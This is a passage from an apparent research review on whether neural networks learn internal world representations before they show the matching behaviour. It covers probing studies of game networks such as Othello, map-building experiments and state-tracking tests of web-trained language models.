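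The remainder depends only on the last two input digits, so a perfect score on it does not show any effect of training. The first digit of the answer can depend on many digits. Its score after 2,000 steps is a sign of early learning, but training accounts for about 9 of its 94 points.

### An internal signal at 2.5% accuracy

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, studied a 30-million-parameter network that applies the same four layers repeatedly before answering. Each question starts from one entity and follows a chain of relations to another. At one point in training, a measure of the network's internal response to the content of two-relation questions was 93.25, above both the control's 88.5 and a preset limit of 89.5. The network's accuracy on new two-relation questions was 2.5%, the same as guessing among the 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir treats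 this as a local observation, not an estimate of when the network acquired the skill.

Separate probes tested for the answers to questions that the network had not yet answered correctly. For questions in English-like sentences, a linear probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an untrained network and 4.8% for a baseline based on how common each answer was. For questions written in symbols, the probe reached 10.2%, while both baselines were at 4.6%. Some information about the answers was present, but very little, especially for the English-like questions.

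The length of this lead in training time is unknown. Lam-Muir had planned to repeat the probe at successive checkpoints, but the test dropped each question once the network answered it correctly. This removed about 9% of the questions at each step, so the probe's score could have changed simply because the remaining questions were different. No fixed set of questions was large enough to use instead, so Lam-Muir didn't plot the score over training.

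With English-like sentences, this network took 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations and then only eight more to master chains of four. During those first 13,055 epochs, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-relation questions right. It may have been building something it could reuse, but these measurements can't show whether it was.

### Do any networks show the other two orders?

Representation and behaviour rose together most clearly in the model trained on robot programs, where the scores of all three probes tracked the share of correct programs over the second half of training (R² of 0.82 to 0.90). But Jin and Rinard's snapshots were widely spaced and could have missed a short lead by either one. They also probed the model on programs it had written itself, so the test changed as the model's behaviour did.

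The city network showed a slight lead, with the coordinate probe beginning to improve just before the answers did.

*World Modeling in Transformers* reports that the taxi network's success on difficult routes and detours closely tracked how accurately its location could be read. The network's legal moves became readable well before its exact location, but this doesn't show that behaviour came first, because both are internal measurements.

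Behaviour can still come first if the test is easy enough. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board makes legal moves almost every time, so a network could do the same before it represents any discs.

### Which comparisons are fair?

Three problems complicate any claim about whether the representation or the behaviour forms first. The probe may compute something that the network doesn't, the internal and behavioural scores may have different thresholds for success, and the probe may decode the answer instead of the state of a world.

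| | Is the result more than the probe's own work? | Do both scores use the same standard? | Is it a world state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Yes, there is no trained probe | Yes, both are losses | No, a method of adding |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, the network draws the image | Yes, the same classifier judges both | No, features of a requested image |
| Billa | Unclear, some scores are high with random weights | No, single tokens and whole answers | No, the answer |
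| Gomezjurado Gonzalez | Yes, beyond a random network and the raw input | No, one digit and the whole answer | No, part of the answer |
| Lam-Muir, answer probes | Yes, but only slightly | Yes, but only for questions answered wrongly | No, the answer |
| Jin and Rinard | Partly, shown by changing the commands' meanings | No, single states and whole programs | Yes |
| *World Modeling in Transformers* | Yes, edits change the moves | No, intersections and whole routes | Yes |

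Two of these studies measure a world state, but neither scores it on the same standard as behaviour. The other two have the fairest scores but don't measure a world state. Reading the answer early is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network's final layer has to contain something close to the next token. A probe there may detect an answer that is almost ready, whatever method produced it. To show that a board or map came first, a probe would have to find the state itself while moves that depend on it were still at chance.

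Repeating interventions at every checkpoint could show when a network starts to use the information a probe can read. In the taxi network, many position edits still failed when the location was already readable at nearly every intersection. The location may therefore have been readable before it fully controlled the network's moves. However, the two measures use different cutoffs, and an edit can also fail because it is crude.

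### Having a representation without using it

The behaviour seems to have lagged behind the representation for different reasons in different networks. In modular addition, the memorized solution still had to fade. In the image generators, the prompt wasn't yet connected to the right activations.

In the Collatz network, the representation itself was incomplete. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze the part that reads the input at several checkpoints and trained a new output part on each for 1,000 steps. The new part got 30% of answers right with the reader from step 2,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. So even though a probe could already find the first digit 94% of the time at step 2,000, most of what a new output part could use came much later. (This result comes from a single run.)

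Large language models can show a similar gap within one prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. They gave four open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, long random walks through a hidden grid or line where each place was named with an unrelated word. As the walk went on, the models' activations for these words came to match the layout.

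The models usually produced a valid next word when the walk continued directly into their own response. They did poorly when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The layout was about equally clear in the activations in both cases.

In a harder test, the models saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and had to apply it to a new word. They got about 40% right on the 4×4 grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty.

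The words' activations also matched the grid less closely in the rule examples than in the walk, so the models may have failed partly because the map was weak where they had to use it. A probe can read the map wherever it is clearest, even if that information doesn't reach the point where the model computes the answer.

Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models tested scored almost perfectly when the coordinates were listed.

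Lepori and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show whether models learn to build such maps before they learn to use them. One of the models was OLMo 2, and running both tests on its published checkpoints would show the order for that model.

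## Do findings from games and synthetic worlds hold for web-trained language models?

Some findings from games and synthetic worlds seem to hold for web-trained language models, though few experiments test this directly. These models can represent the state of a situation and use it. Like networks trained on expert games or shortest routes, they can also do well on ordinary tasks but fail to track the state after an unusual change. It is less certain that training data, model size and training time affect them as they do small networks.

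### How web text differs from a game record

An Othello game takes place in one world with exact rules, and the board determines the legal moves at every step. Web text describes many different situations, most of them only in part. If a story mentions that a woman put her keys in a drawer, the next hundred words may not depend on where the keys are, so a model can predict those words well without tracking the keys.

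Even so, web text may offer many examples to learn from. If only one token in 1,000 depended on some hidden state, a trillion tokens would still contain a billion examples, close to the 1.2 billion moves in Othello-GPT's 20 million games. But Othello-GPT's examples all concern the same 64 squares, while those in web text are spread over a huge number of worlds, many of which appear only a few times.

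People also choose what to write about, leaving out what every reader knows and describing some places in far more detail than others. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models therefore learn the compressed picture of the world that people think with, not the physical world itself. But people often explain things that game records don't contain. A language model can read the rule for how a knight moves, while a network trained on chess moves has to infer it from examples.

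Language models are also trained further after they learn to predict text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) imitates the whole process in chess by training on human games, then on synthetic examples of reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning on puzzles. Most experiments on world representations in games cover only the first stage.

### What would the findings predict?

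If random data helps because it covers more of the world, language models should be weakest in situations that people rarely bring about or describe. Chess could test this, because the chess games OpenAI selected for GPT-4's training were all by players rated 1800 or higher, according to a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. The results from small chess networks suggest that such a model would break the rules more often after random openings. But nobody has published a comparison with a copy of GPT-4 trained on random games, and GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of ordinary text about chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) notes that openings, annotated games and lessons are so common online that it is hard to tell transferable skill from exposure.

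The results on multiple tasks predict that language models form shared maps, because people write about the distances, directions and roads between the same places. They also suggest a model could keep separate maps of regions that writers rarely connect.

Larger models should do better on the same data, as they do when researchers probe for place coordinates, but the mix of data can matter more than size. *UniMaia* (2026) compared how well a chess program followed instructions when different language models processed them. One larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family, and a model trained on both chess and ordinary text did best. These results don't show which model represented the board best.

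The finding that world representations form early in training is harder to apply to language models. A small network trained on a game or synthetic world sees examples from that whole world from the first updates, while a language model's training data may mention Paris constantly and a particular village only twice. If linear representations of facts depend on the number of mentions, a map of Europe could form early in training and a map of the village late or never. The timing would then depend on how often the model has seen text about a place rather than on the fraction of training completed.

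### Does pretraining on text help a model learn Othello?

Yuan and Søgaard trained two versions of each of seven models on Othello, one starting from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on text. Three of the models are small (GPT-2, BART and T5), Flan-T5 has 3 billion parameters, and Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 have 7 billion each. If text teaches a model a general method for tracking states, the pretrained versions should need fewer games.

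Mostly they needed more. The table shows how often the top-rated move was illegal, averaged over the seven models.

| Training games | From random weights | From pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 expert | 27.8% | 37.8% |
| 20,000 expert | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| All expert games (about 112,000) | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| 2,000 random | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| 20,000 random | 31.2% | 34.6% |
| 200,000 random | 17.1% | 28.1% |
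| 2 million random | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| All random games (about 24 million) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The pretrained version made more errors in 38 of the 49 comparisons, leaving out the last row, where every model did almost perfectly. Mistral was the main exception, as its pretrained version made fewer errors in five of seven comparisons. No model's error rate fell below 0.1% with two million games, so all of them needed between two million and 24 million random games to reach that level.

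Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language may interfere with learning the structure of the game. The training method could also explain part of the difference. They used default settings throughout, which may not suit both kinds of starting weights. For Llama-2 and Mistral, they describe training only a small set of added weights and keeping the rest fixed, which limits how far a pretrained model can adapt. The models also received only lists of moves, which gave them little opportunity to use any knowledge of the rules from pretraining.

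The experiment therefore shows that pretraining gives little head start on this task, but not that it prevents a model from representing the board. Producing legal moves is also a weak test of whether a model represents the board. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, even those trained from random weights on all the random games made errors 2.8% to 5.5% of the time. An error rate below 0.1% per move would imply less than about 0.2% for two moves.

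### Did the seven models learn the same board?

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal features. They gave two models the same moves, recorded the final-layer activations F₁ and F₂, and looked for the linear map W that best turns one into the other:

W* = argmin over W of ‖WF₁ − F₂‖

Yuan and Søgaard then measured the average cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the real ones on other games. A supervised version of the method learned the map from 1,000 games with matched positions, while an unsupervised version had to find it without knowing which activations belonged together. Across seven pairs of models, the scores ranged from 69% to 97%. The abstract gives "up to 99%", which is higher than any score in the results. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

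It seems weaker because the method never compares the activations with a real board, so it can't show that the shared features represent one. Two models could also match in the last layer just because they predict similar moves, and there is no untrained baseline.

Another problem is that all the models had trained on only 20,000 games. At that point, between 24% and 38% of their top-rated moves in random games were illegal, so they could hardly have shared an accurate representation of the board. They had also all started from random weights, so their similarity provides no evidence about web-trained models. Finally, BART and Mistral matched better on random games without supervision (97.2%) than with it (79.1%), which is odd because the supervised method uses more information.

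### Can a language model build a map from pairs of places?

Xia, Chen and colleagues (*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, 2025) tested a pretrained model on a task much like Park's map of cities, but in English sentences. They placed 1,024 invented locations on a 100 × 100 kilometre map. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 500 million parameters, on statements of the distance and compass bearing from one location to another, without ever giving it coordinates.

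After training on 80% of the pairs of locations, the model gave the distances for the other pairs with an average error of 0.11%. A probe with two hidden layers predicted the positions of locations outside its own training set with an average error of 1.2 kilometres. Before the map training, the error was 39 kilometres, about the same as always guessing the middle of the map, so the accurate map must have come from the new sentences.

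The error was still only 2.1 kilometres when the model trained on 40% of the pairs. But each location was still paired with about 400 others, far more than needed to determine its position. The experiment shows that a language model can combine local descriptions into one map, but it doesn't test coverage as sparse and uneven as that of web text.

Xia and colleagues then trained the model on shortest routes between the locations, leaving out 200 of them, and tested it on routes between those 200. The model never produced an exact shortest route, but its routes usually headed in the right direction, and their starting points were off by 5.3 kilometres on average, compared with 49.3 kilometres for a copy without the distance training. So the map learned from one task helped with another, as we would expect from Park's results. When training included routes between the 200 locations and the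 others, the model found the exact shortest route between two of the 200 in 84% of cases.

The model was also fragile in the same way as the taxi networks. Xia and colleagues changed one important step in each of 10,000 routes that the model had completed correctly, then let it continue.

| Change to one step | Next road chosen correctly | Average distance from the destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
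| Different distance along the road | 58.8% | 20 km |
| Different road | 11.9% | 27 km |
| Opposite direction | 43.6% | 56 km |

The model recovered better at points where the training routes often turned. On unaltered routes, a probe could read the model's current position at every step with an R² of 0.99, so again a readable position didn't guarantee a usable map. These results fit the finding that a network trained on shortest routes learns too little about what happens after a wrong turn. However, Xia and colleagues didn't train a copy on random routes, so they can't show that random data would have fixed the problem.

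The training also destroyed the model's general language ability. The experiment therefore shows what a pretrained model can learn when nearly all its new data describe one world, whereas a web-trained model has to keep its maps alongside everything else it learns from its data.

### Filling gaps in Los Angeles and London

Chu and colleagues used real and much less regular data. They found that three recent models could barely describe locations in Los Angeles and London, then fine-tuned them on Airbnb listings from some parts of each city and tested them on regions they had left out. A model with a consistent map should be able to infer what these regions are like from what it has learned about the surrounding areas.

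They presented locations in several ways, including grid cell numbers, coordinates written as text, and a continuous code, a list of 144 numbers designed to reflect the relative positions of places. The table shows how closely the generated descriptions matched the real ones in meaning (BERTScore, higher is better), averaged over the three models.

| | Los Angeles, training locations | Los Angeles, regions left out | London, training locations | London, regions left out |
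|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell number | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.557 |
| Continuous code | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| Copying the four nearest listings | – | 0.521 | – | 0.531 |

The first row is a useful baseline because the number of an unfamiliar grid cell contains no information about where the cell is. Models given coordinates did clearly better in the regions left out, which suggests that they had learned something about how descriptions vary across the city. They also did better than copying from the nearest listings, but that comparison is less demanding because a model can score well by writing a typical description, while a copied listing contains details that fit only one address.

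Text coordinates worked best for locations the models had trained on. The continuous code worked best in the gaps between them, though its advantage was small (0.010 in Los Angeles and 0.004 in London). An exact coordinate is a good label for a memorised description, but nearby coordinates can look quite different as text. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave their orbit network positions as separate bins.

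Chu and colleagues also used the generated descriptions as extra training data for a separate program that locates places from text. Descriptions from the models with the continuous code helped slightly, but those from the models with text coordinates didn't consistently help. This is modest evidence for a map, and it comes from models fine-tuned on the cities in question, not trained on web text alone.

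### Three people in three seats

Vafa and colleagues used a seating puzzle to apply their compression and distinction tests to language models, without first training the models on the puzzle. Three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats. Each statement rules out some of the six possible arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain.

For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" allow only the order A, B, C, and "C is in seat 3" and "A is two seats away from C" allow only that same order. A model that tracks the state should accept or reject the same further statements after either pair. The researchers checked up to five further statements for each of 100 states and let the models reason in writing before answering. The table shows five of the eight models.

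| | Complete puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 70B | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Vafa and colleagues write that every model scored 40% or lower on compression, but their results list Qwen 1.5 110B at 53%. Whichever figure is right, models that solved nearly every complete puzzle often gave inconsistent answers about partial ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models lacked a coherent world model.

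The scores may make the models look more confused than they were, because a single disagreement fails a state. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it will pass all five comparisons with probability

(p² + (1 − p)²)⁵

A score of 0.21 corresponds to a *p* of about 84%, so GPT-4 could have scored this low by making scattered mistakes in its written reasoning. But 84% is poor for a puzzle with six arrangements, especially for a model that solved every complete puzzle. Giving a model the same statements twice would show how many disagreements come from chance.

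### Do newer models keep track better?

No one seems to have published a rerun of the seating test on models from 2026, so those scores describe an earlier generation. Newer logic tests are much harder, but solving their puzzles doesn't show whether a model would treat two equivalent sets of clues alike. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) describes one such test, whose puzzles have up to six entities and six properties, allowing up to about 10¹⁷ possible solutions.

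*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports the closest recent experiment to a compression test. Two models received the same information about a task in different orders, and both succeeded less often when an ambiguous request came before the clarification than after it. The paper acknowledges that this could partly be because the models give more weight to recent text.

In chess, newer models make fewer errors about the current position. When models commented on games in *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided such errors, but without tools their suggested continuations became inconsistent after several moves. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly found that newer models are much less likely to contradict themselves on one of its examples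 of failed state tracking. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) reports that as a task gets longer, one more step can sometimes make an agent lose a state that it had tracked well until then.

A model can also give a correct response while getting the underlying state wrong, just as it can make a legal move in a game while getting the board wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave models a simulated environment's state, an action and the code that carries it out, and asked for both the resulting message and the new state. On steps that changed the state, GPT-5.4 gave the right message 75.7% of the time and the right state 22.7% of the time. Four of the other six models had similar gaps. A complete state probably has more parts to get wrong than a message does, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

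Written reasoning may be the biggest difference between web-trained language models and the networks in the game experiments. A chess network has to hold the board in its activations, while a reasoning model can write the state down. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied a Qwen3-8B agent that had to notice whether a file was locked after an announcement changed the file's status. With its own reasoning, the agent moved the file 37 times when it was unlocked and 4 times when it was locked. With the reasoning written for the opposite case inserted instead, it moved the file 4 times when it was unlocked and 39 times when it was locked.

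Activations can also carry the state. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used short texts in which objects swap places, and copied activations from one text into the model's processing of another. This could change where the model located an object, even though the text stayed the same. When the model reasoned in writing, however, it worked through the swaps again from the text, which undid the effect of the copied activations. An accurate answer from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that its activations held the right state before it started reasoning.

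Written reasoning doesn't always help. When Lepori and colleagues removed it on their grid and line tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better.

Some language models can also write out a world as a program. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five models turned descriptions of games and social situations into runnable programs. For the open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed the basic checks on all 27 attempts, while the other three each passed on 16 or 17. But programs that passed often differed in structure from the reference version, usually by adding things. These differences aren't always errors, because some of the descriptions can reasonably be modeled in more than one way.

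### Possible in principle, or only when the data demand it?

One view is that games show what next-token prediction can produce. Othello-GPT was never given the board, but it computed the board state and used it to choose moves. This refutes the claim that sequence prediction can only teach a network surface correlations. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa gives a practical reason for using synthetic worlds: "We needed test beds where we know what the world model is."

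The opposing view is that games show only what next-token prediction produces when a model must track the state to predict well. Random Othello games require this at every step, but web text seldom does, so a model could do well on web text by combining partial rules and common phrases.

Much of the support for the second view comes from the experiments with expert games, shortest routes and orbits, where the networks learned mainly what helped their predictions. But the two views are compatible, because one is about what networks can learn and the other is about the conditions under which they learn it. The experiment with swapped objects suggests that web text sometimes meets those conditions, at least for simple states that matter in many kinds of text. It is much less clear whether web text meets them for a city's street plan or a chess position that no player would reach.

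Researchers could test this by mixing game records into ordinary training text. Othello-GPT's games would make up roughly 0.1% of a trillion-token training set. Researchers could train several models on the same text, varying the number of random or expert games. Probing and editing the models' activations would show whether they still learn to represent the board when doing so helps predict only about one token in a thousand, and whether random games keep their advantage over expert ones.
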